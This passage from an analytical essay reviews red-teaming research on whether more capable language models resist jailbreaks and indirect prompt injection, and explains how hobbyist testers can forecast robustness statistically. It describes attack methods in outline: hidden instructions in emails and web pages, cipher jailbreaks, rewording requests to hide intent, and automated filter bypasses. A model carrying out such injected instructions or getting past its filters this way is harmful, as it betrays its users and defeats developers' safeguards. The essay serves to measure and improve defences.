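An R² of 0.097 does not rule out an effect of capability. If the comparison covered 19 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.17 to 0.67, which includes both no link and a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger, because several models came from the same developers and shared weaknesses. AISI was suitably cautious in saying it had "not yet seen strong evidence" that more capable systems resist attacks better.

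### Later tests of prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Gray Swan contest, with newer models. This time 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, all by hiding instructions in emails, web pages, code and similar material. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack also had to keep the agent from revealing in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the more capable models.

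The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models again resisted attacks slightly better. If there were no link, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. But the earlier result was in the same direction, and together the two weak results make a small positive link between capability and robustness more likely than not. The organisers had turned off extended thinking in most of the models, which could have hidden part of the benefit of capability, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended thinking on and still did worst.

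*INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, gives less support to the idea that robustness rises with capability. GPT-5 followed the injected instructions in 26.3% of tests, compared with 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5. Rates also varied widely among small models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 8.4% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 41.9%.

To resist a prompt injection, a model has to tell its user's instructions apart from a stranger's, whereas to resist a jailbreak it has to refuse its own user's request. Capability might help with one more than the other, so the correlations between capability and resistance to prompt injection are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

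### Model size

Correlations across commercial models don't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other differences between companies. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) removes many of those differences by comparing models of different sizes trained in the same way. The models came from two open-weight families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker added a short string of text, found by automated search, to make the model change a correct answer.

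Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack worked nearly every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, making a model more than 50 times larger increased the attack's success rate. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although training them took more computing power overall. They also resisted the same kind of attack better when it was placed elsewhere near the end of the text, but no model resisted it well when it was placed at the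 beginning.

This supports a modest version of the optimistic hypothesis. Larger models learned more from each example of an attack, but someone still had to give them the examples. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, and the larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers think this is because the developer had already given those models safety training.

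The researchers also compared the computing power that each side needs. Their results roughly follow

A = k × Dᵇ

where *D* is the computing power spent on adversarial training and *A* is what an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time. In every model they studied, *b* was less than 1, which favours the attacker. If *b* were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much on defence would force the attacker to spend only twice as much.

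But *k* was higher for larger models, so the same effort on defence made a larger model harder to attack. If that trend continued, defenders could eventually have the advantage. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes mainly from small classifiers and one form of defence, so it is far from enough to forecast the robustness of commercial chatbots.

### The gap between attacker and target

The best evidence that capability improves robustness comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 target models, including leading systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in over 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used methods that imitate human persuasion and role-play, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers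 measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

More capable models were better at attacking and harder to break. The highest success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then sharply once the target scored higher. A curve based on targets' capability had an R² of 0.83, far higher than the R² from the Gray Swan contest.

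To make predictions, Panfilov and colleagues used the gap between the two models. They first converted each score *p* with the logit function, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's, and their typical curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They applied this to a human attacker, whom they assumed would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives these predictions:

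| Target's score | Predicted success rate of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If the curve holds, people will find it very hard to talk much smarter models into misbehaving. The curve for Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results fairly well for leading commercial models, which the researchers had not used to fit it. This is considerably stronger evidence than a hobbyist's impression.

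One reason for caution is that the R² of 0.83 leaves out four early Llama models that were far more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Leaving out the four early models is reasonable when studying the typical pattern, but they are the clearest sign in the study that a developer's choices can outweigh capability.

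The researchers fitted each target's curve by keeping the target the same and changing the attacker, so the curve shows that stronger attackers succeed more often. The claim that smarter targets are more robust depends on comparing targets that had different safety training. Every commercial reasoning model in the test outscored every attacker, and those models also came from companies with large safety budgets.

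The forecast is also sensitive to the last few points on the benchmark. Raising the target's score from 95% to 99% cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of about 16, though a four-point difference in score might partly reflect errors in the test's questions.

Finally, the curve predicts failure for an attacker of fixed ability, but people can use each new model to help them attack the next. If the attacker's and target's converted scores rise by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the predicted success rate. AISI's experts, who build automated tools, were still finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in 2026.

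Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in prompt injection (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). They report that saved attacks from Gray Swan's contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from teams of AI agents that shared notes and their best attacks so far. The agents tried to make a target do something unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's vital signs when it was meant to be booking a tutor.

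The new attacker succeeded against even the most robust models tested, though the researchers had turned off the defences outside the Gemini models. When they gave the attacker a more capable model, every target was much less resistant to it. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly, despite high scores on capability benchmarks.

### Time to think

Many recent models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. Researchers can therefore make a model more capable without changing its training or filters, which isolates the effect of capability on robustness unusually well.

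In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more thinking time made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more resistant to attacks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained hidden instructions. With enough thinking time, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in most of the tests, even though the models had no special training against the attacks.

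At very low levels of thinking, the relationship sometimes reversed. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, a model that hardly thought couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. A little more thinking made the attack work better, and much more thinking made it fail. Both hypotheses about capability were therefore right in this experiment, at different levels of effort.

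The improvement was less consistent for harmful requests. More thinking helped against a collection of existing jailbreaks but did little against an AI attacker that could keep rewording its request. That attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model thought. It typically removed any sign of bad intent, turning a request for help with hiding something dangerous into a general question about online privacy. More thinking helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't reveal an intention the user has hidden. Zaremba and colleagues point out that answering the reworded question may not break any rule.

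Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without being told which level they were facing. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
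| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each level had too few successes to distinguish the three middle figures, but luck alone would rarely produce a twofold gap between the highest and lowest. This is good evidence of a real effect on jailbreaks when testers adapt their attacks. The effect is small compared with the 40-fold increase in expert time that AISI found between two systems.

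Later work found limits to the benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that extra thinking also made several smaller open models more robust. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, more thinking made models consistently less robust, possibly because longer reasoning gives attackers more to exploit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and that model size didn't explain the pattern. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

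### Capability, time and spending

Newer models are usually more capable than older ones, and their developers have usually put more effort into defending them. Either change could make a newer model harder to break, and comparing models by release date can't separate their effects.

Suppose two companies each release an old model that scores 50 on a capability test and a new one that scores 80. Attacks work 40% of the time on both old models. Company A builds new filters, and the success rate on its new model falls to 10%. Company B does nothing, and its rate stays at 40%. Although capability has no effect in this example, the average success rate falls from 40% for the old models to 25% for the new ones, and plotting success rate against capability for all four models gives an R² of 0.33, more than three times the Gray Swan figure.

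Plotting all companies' models together could also hide a real effect of capability. If some of the most capable models come from the companies that spend least on safety, the plot could look flat even if each company's models become more robust as they become more capable. The low R² from the contest is therefore weaker evidence against the optimistic hypothesis than it appears.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested jailbreaks on models from four developers and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most resistant and Pixtral Large the least, with GPT-5 and Qwen Omni in between. The four families ranked in the same order in the previous generation, although every developer had released a more capable model since then. If capability were the main cause of robustness, a family's rank should change as its scores on capability benchmarks rise or fall relative to the others. A stable order is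 easier to explain by lasting differences in how developers train and protect their models.

This fits AISI's view that effort and money matter more to robustness than capability does. That view is a judgement by people who attacked many systems, not a controlled estimate of each factor's effect.

The experiments suggest that larger models gain more from each adversarial example, and that extra thinking helps most when a model is already robust. A developer that keeps investing in safeguards may therefore get better results from the same work as its models improve, while one that invests little should expect much less, as the open-weight models in Kurakin's tests illustrate. A forecast for a particular company's next model should give more weight to the company's record and plans than to the model's expected capability.

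### What a successful attacker gets

Even if capability makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed, it may make the successful ones more useful to attackers. Many jailbreaks make a model do extra work, such as reading an encoded question or keeping up a complicated role. This can make its answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax.

At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the jailbreak tax in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and had the models answer harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from professional red teamers, and 19 used a cipher.

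| Model | Relative loss of accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 7.1 |

The relative loss is the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy without a jailbreak. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Ciphers were an important reason for the difference. The researchers found several that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not, just as the smarter crossword bot could read Morse code. Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated method, lowered Opus 4.6's by 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's filters 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that had them.

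Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from how often each jailbreak got past the safeguards, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.6 was easier to jailbreak than Haiku 4.5. Most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't defeat Anthropic's current filters. The study covered only one company's models and assumed that a jailbreak affects harmless questions in the same way as harmful ones. Performance may also drop more on harder tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance on average.

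Still, a lower jailbreak tax can change whether a new model looks safer. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on an old model and 1,000 on its successor. The new model is much harder to break, but at full ability it could do twice as much harm. For the effect of a jailbreak on each model's abilities, the example borrows the figures for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
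| Attacks that succeed | 20% | 8% |
| Ability kept when jailbroken | 66.9% | 92.3% |
| Harm per success at full ability | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Expected harm from 1,000 attempts | 134 units | 148 units |

The success rate falls by 60%, but expected harm rises by about 10%. Someone who ignored the jailbreak tax would have calculated that expected harm fell from 200 units to 160 and concluded that the new model was safer. Expected harm would fall only if the new model's success rate were below about 7.2%.

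Harm is unlikely to be exactly proportional to accuracy. If an attacker needs five steps in a row to succeed, and the jailbreak cuts each step's chance of success by the same share, the old model keeps only 13% of its ability to finish the task and the new one keeps 67%. Expected harm would roughly quadruple, from 27 units to 107, even though the new model resisted far more attacks.

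## Forecasting from small samples and few generations

The example above treated each model's success rate as known. Someone who spends an evening trying to break a new model has to estimate that rate from a handful of attempts and then guess the next version's rate from two or three such estimates. Making more attempts on each model improves the estimates, but the forecast still relies on only two or three versions.

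### Twenty tries on each version

A tester tries 20 times to get answers out of the old crossword bot and 20 times with its successor. Four attempts work on the old bot and one works on the new one. The success rate seems to have fallen from 20% to 5%, which most people would call a clear improvement.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap this large. If the two bots are equally robust, the five successes could have fallen anywhere among the 40 tries. There are 658,008 ways to place them, and 96,900 of those put exactly four on the old bot:

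P(four on the old bot) = 96,900 / 658,008 ≈ 14.7%

All five would land on the old bot another 2.4% of the time. Gaps in the other direction are just as likely, so two identical bots would produce a gap at least this big about 34% of the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.34).

The bots may still differ in robustness, because 20 tries are too few to tell. If the tester had got 20 successes in 100 tries and then 5 in 100, *p* would be about 0.002. The tester would need nearly 90 tries on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the success rate from 20% to 5% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

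A tester who never succeeds has learned less than it seems. The highest success rate *s* that would still produce 20 failures in a row at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − s)²⁰ = 0.05, so s ≈ 14%

So 20 failures are compatible with a jailbreak that works one time in seven. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures.

Low success rates matter because attackers can keep trying. If each independent try has a 1% chance of working, a tester who makes 20 tries has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

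It matters whether the attempts are independent. One bot might break on each prompt 1% of the time, while another always breaks on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. The average success rate against both is 1%. Resending one random prompt 100 times would break the first bot at least once 63% of the time, but the second only 1% of the time.

Real models seem to respond consistently to some prompts and variably to others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models, ten times each, and had a judge model score every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harm). Most prompts got the same score all ten times. But for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter they differed by at least 0.75. Some of that spread may come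 from the judge, which used the StrongREJECT instructions that Huang and colleagues found unreliable.

A tester who sends each prompt once could easily get a misleading result, and the risk is greater if the number of tries differs between versions. Unequal tries can make two identical models look very different. If a prompt works 20% of the time on both, a tester who sends it five times to the old model and once to the new one has a 67% chance of at least one success with the old model and a 20% chance with the new one.

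### Six successes out of seven

Failure First's *Capability Does Not Imply Safety* (2026), a small study of old and new jailbreaks, originally reported that attacks exploiting a model's reasoning worked 85.7% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. That was six successes in seven prompts, so the decimal place suggests more precision than there was.

Allowing for luck, six out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. That range is wide, but it would still have been enough to call the model highly vulnerable.

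The true figure was probably far lower. In a correction dated 8 February 2026, Failure First explained that its keyword-based scoring program had mistaken helpful, step-by-step maths explanations for harmful answers. The attacks added a harmful request to a complicated harmless question, and the models mostly answered the harmless question and ignored the rest. A retest scored answers by whether they contained usable harmful content. With 20 to 25 prompts on each of eight models, success rates ranged from 4% to 17%, and the Llama model's was 8%.

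The corrected rate is far outside the range of 42% to 100% because that range accounted only for chance in the choice of prompts. This kind of calculation cannot correct for a scoring program that counts the wrong thing, and scoring a thousand prompts the same way would have narrowed the range around the wrong rate.

The retest is also too small to rank the models. One success in 25 prompts is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 20%. Failure First found no statistically significant link between a model's size and its success rate, but still describes its original theory, that mid-sized models are the most vulnerable, as "directionally supported", which overstates the evidence. Still, the study kept the original claim on the page next to the correction, while nobody rechecks most launch-day reports.

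### Predicting rare failures from a small test

Testers learn more from a failed attempt if they can measure how close it came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they tested a model on a few hundred prompts to predict how it would respond to many thousands.

A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first try might get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted answer its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both seem safe in an ordinary test even though one would produce the unwanted answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion.

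The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*, where one prompt in *n* scores at least that high.
4. Extend the line to larger values of *n* to estimate the most effective prompt in a much larger collection.

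In an invented example, the most effective prompt in a typical batch of 100 causes a failure once in 10⁶ tries, and the most effective in a batch of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most effective of 10,000 prompts would therefore cause a failure about once in 460 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sent each of the original 100 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

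To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely two 2024 Claude models and their base models were to give particular harmful answers. When they used 900 prompts to predict how likely the most effective of 90,000 was to get such an answer, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were.

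The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they falsely reassure developers.

The method assumes that the small test and the large collection contain the same kinds of prompts. It doesn't cover an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something new. The line also depends on only ten prompts, so an unusual batch can skew it. The researchers could mostly read the probabilities directly from the model, but a hobbyist using a chat window would have to resend each prompt thousands of times.

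The method forecasts what the same model will do under heavier use, so its success is not evidence that anyone can extrapolate from one version to the next.

### Extrapolating from earlier versions

Two of the studies that searched for new attacks on each model provide a small test of forecasting by extending a trend. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, the attack success rates for the four generations were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, they were 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

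A forecaster could have predicted each new rate in several ways. The simplest is to assume that it will be the same as last time. A believer in trends would draw a straight line through the last two rates and extend it. A third option is to average all the earlier rates. Drawing a line takes two earlier versions, which leaves only three rates to predict. The table gives each forecast, with its error in percentage points in brackets:

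| Model | Actual rate | Same as last time | Straight line | Average of earlier rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 19.0% (15) | 16.7% (17) | 20.2% (14) |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 33.7% (21) | 48.4% (36) | 24.7% (12) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 2.72% (5) | −0.32% (9) | 4.24% (4) |

The average did best every time and the straight line did worst. For Fable 5.1, the straight line predicted a success rate below zero.

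These three forecasts are an illustration and can't show that trends in robustness never continue. The line did worse because the rate changed direction each time, which could easily be chance. If the rates in both series were random scatter around a fixed level, there would be a 28% chance of the rate changing direction all three times. The Claude result is also weaker evidence because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, which may have caused some of the rise, and because Fable 5.1 is a point release rather than a new generation.

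In other series, the line would have been more accurate than repeating the last result. Franco's tree-search results for child safety were 18.6%, 10.2% and 5.5%. The line through the first two rates predicts 1.8% for Fable 5.1, which is slightly closer to the actual 5.5% than 10.2% is. The line is also closer for 0DIN's catalogue of known attacks, where 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. But developers can train against known attacks, so a steady fall there is less surprising.

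More generally, a line through two points is unreliable because any error in the latest measurement affects the forecast twice, once in the starting point and again in the slope. If robustness isn't changing and the measurements are merely noisy, the line's typical error is about 1.7 times that of assuming no change.

Mitra's three runs on Gemma 2 show how much this can matter. They gave rates from 9.7% to 30.6%, and someone who did only one run might have got either figure. Extrapolating from Gemma 1's average, they would have forecast −1.9% for Gemma 3 with the low run and 39.9% with the high run. The true figure was 33.7%, so someone who happened to get the high run would have seemed skilled at forecasting.

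Testing each model more thoroughly makes its measured rate more precise, but it doesn't add model versions to forecast from. Franco made 15,652 attempts on each Claude model, enough that luck in the individual attempts should shift each rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point. A forecast for the next version would still rest on three models. Mitra declined to fit any curve to the four Gemma generations, arguing that four points are too few to distinguish a real pattern from noise.

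A sensible starting forecast is that a new model will behave like the previous one. OpenAI's researchers replayed old conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, and their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

The forecast also needs a wide range. Of the five changes between successive versions in the Gemma and Claude series, the largest fall was nearly two-thirds and the largest rise was a tripling. Applying that range to Fable 5.1's rate of 8% gives a forecast of 3% to 25% for its successor under the same test. Five changes are too few to estimate how often the actual rate would fall outside such a range, but giving one is more honest than extending a downward trend to a single number.

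### How much one report should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a new version is more robust than the last, and then reads a post by a user who found it harder to break. By Bayes' rule, the size of the update depends on how often users would post the same thing if robustness hadn't risen. That could be quite often, since developers block old prompts and many users try only those.

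All the numbers in this example are invented. If robustness rose, a user reports that the model is harder to break 80% of the time. If it didn't, the user reports the same thing 60% of the time. Then

P(rose | report) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%

The report adds seven percentage points to the forecaster's belief that robustness has risen. If the user had instead found the model no harder to break, the belief would have dropped to 33%, because that result is twice as likely when robustness hasn't risen (40% against 20%). The unexpected report would change the belief more, so it deserves more attention.

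Odds are often easier to work with. Each report of "harder to break" multiplies the odds that robustness rose by 80/60, or 4/3. Ten independent reports would multiply them by (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, and raise the forecaster's probability from 50% to 95%.

Ten reports from one forum are unlikely to be independent. The users may have copied the same jailbreak from the same thread, in which case the developer only had to block one prompt to make all ten attempts fail. Anyone who knew this could have predicted nine of the reports from the other one, so the nine would add nothing and the right answer would still be 57%. Users also read one another's posts before writing their own, and someone who expects a model to be hard to jailbreak may give up sooner.

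Most forums probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent answers a group of similar ones is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where *n* is the number of answers and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten reports and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.8. Using that in place of ten gives a belief of roughly 63%, though the formula was designed for averages and is only a rough guide here.

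A few dissenting testers can cancel out the evidence from a majority. Suppose a forecaster expects eight of ten independent testers to find the new version harder to break if robustness rose, and six of ten if it didn't. If seven find it harder, the forecaster's belief that robustness rose should barely change, going from 50% to 48%. A forum where most people agree that a model is tougher may therefore be no evidence that it is, particularly since people who found no difference are less likely to post.

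The post changes a forecast about the next version even less than it changes the estimate for the version users have already tried. If the forecaster thinks the next version has a 60% chance of improving when this one did and a 50% chance when it didn't, reading the post raises the forecast for the next version from 55% to 55.7%.

A better test can be far more informative than a large number of posts. If a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time but reports a false one only 10% of the time, a single positive result raises a forecaster's probability that the model improved from 50% to 89%. The hobbyist notices real improvements at least as often, so the gain comes entirely from fewer false reports of progress.

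### Forecasts that people have scored

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best results that any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark measured adversarial robustness in image recognition, meaning how often a system still identifies a small picture correctly after an attacker has subtly altered it. These were the results for the first year:

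| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress beat the forecast on every benchmark except robustness. Robustness fell short by less than four points, within the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely, while the mathematics and exam results were both above their ranges. Forecasters with money at stake therefore expected AI to become robust faster than it did, and badly underestimated how fast it would become capable. The robustness result is weak evidence about chatbots, because it covers a single year and tested AI on altered pictures.

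Forecasters in the contest also had an easier question than hobbyists do. The best result achieved so far can't fall, but a company's next model can easily be worse than its last, so it is riskier for hobbyists to assume steady progress.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) scored the next round of forecasts, but only for mathematics and the exam questions. This time Steinhardt had also entered predictions, and both results fell comfortably within the predicted ranges. AI experts forecast better than Steinhardt's impression from the year before had suggested. That impression came from "informal hallway conversations", while the new forecasts were formal and numerical, with a small reward for accuracy. The experts who chose to take part may also have been better forecasters than those in the earlier conversations.

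Steinhardt concluded that experts' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their casual remarks. A forum post predicting that the next model will be even safer is much closer to a casual remark, because it usually has no number, date or rule for deciding whether it came true.

Steinhardt reviewed the reasoning behind the personal forecasts and found another mistake. The mathematics forecast accounted only for ways systems could improve, and not for the possibility that a new record-holder would be worse in some respects, such as having been trained on less mathematical text. Robustness forecasts could have the same flaw, since a new version may have looser filters or a redesigned model whose safety training works less well.

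Nobody seems to have run a comparable public contest on jailbreaks. The closest thing to a scored forecast is Katie Moussouris's prediction about the Fable 5 bypass. She had read the report, and seems to have been wrong about whether Anthropic could block that one technique but right about the downside for defenders. Predicting how well a future model will resist every technique is much harder.

### Records that would be worth more

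Hobbyists could make their reports much more useful without statistical expertise, mostly by keeping prompts fixed, logging failures, and recording dates and time spent.

Testers who reuse the same prompts can compare versions prompt by prompt, and so learn more from a small sample. For example, 24 of 40 prompts might work on the old version and 15 on the new one. Comparing those totals gives a *p* of about 0.07. Suppose 12 of the prompts worked on both versions, 12 only on the old one, 3 only on the new one and 13 on neither. The tester can set aside the 25 prompts that gave the same result on both versions, which leaves 12 that stopped working and 3 that started working. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen only 3.5% of the time.

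It also helps to send each prompt several times and record how often it works. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak which worked strongly on one model was more likely to work on another, especially when the two models processed ordinary text in similar ways. If a prompt worked ten times out of ten on the old version and never works on its successor, something has probably changed. If it worked only once in ten tries, ten failures on the successor are weak evidence of change, because a prompt with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row on an identical model about 35% of the time.

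**Logging failures** as well as successes gives the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a rate. The log should include full replies, because scoring rules can turn out to be wrong, as Failure First found. The tester can then rescore old replies under a better rule, ideally with a friend who doesn't know which version wrote each one.

Testers should record the date of each test because a model can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-4o did when an update made it sycophantic for a few days. They should also record the exact version and whether the replies came from an app or the API, since filters and system prompts can differ between the two.

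The main weakness of fixed prompts is that developers may have blocked them, and the simplest way to make up for this is to also search for new attacks for a set time. After running the saved set, the tester could spend exactly two hours on each version looking for new attacks and write down when each one first worked. If nothing worked, the tester could report "nothing in two hours" rather than "I couldn't break it", which might mean ten minutes or a whole weekend. Stating the time lets other people combine the result with their own.

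The tester can easily add a forecast before the next release, such as "There is a 60% chance that fewer than 15 of my 40 prompts will work." Forecasts like this are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means it happened and 0 means it didn't. A forecast of 60% that turns out wrong scores 0.36, and a forecast of 95% that turns out wrong scores 0.90, so the penalty for misplaced confidence is severe. One company may release only a few major versions in a year, so any one person's record builds slowly. Several testers who used the same rules on different companies' models could find out much sooner whether their forecasts were any better than predicting the same result as last time.
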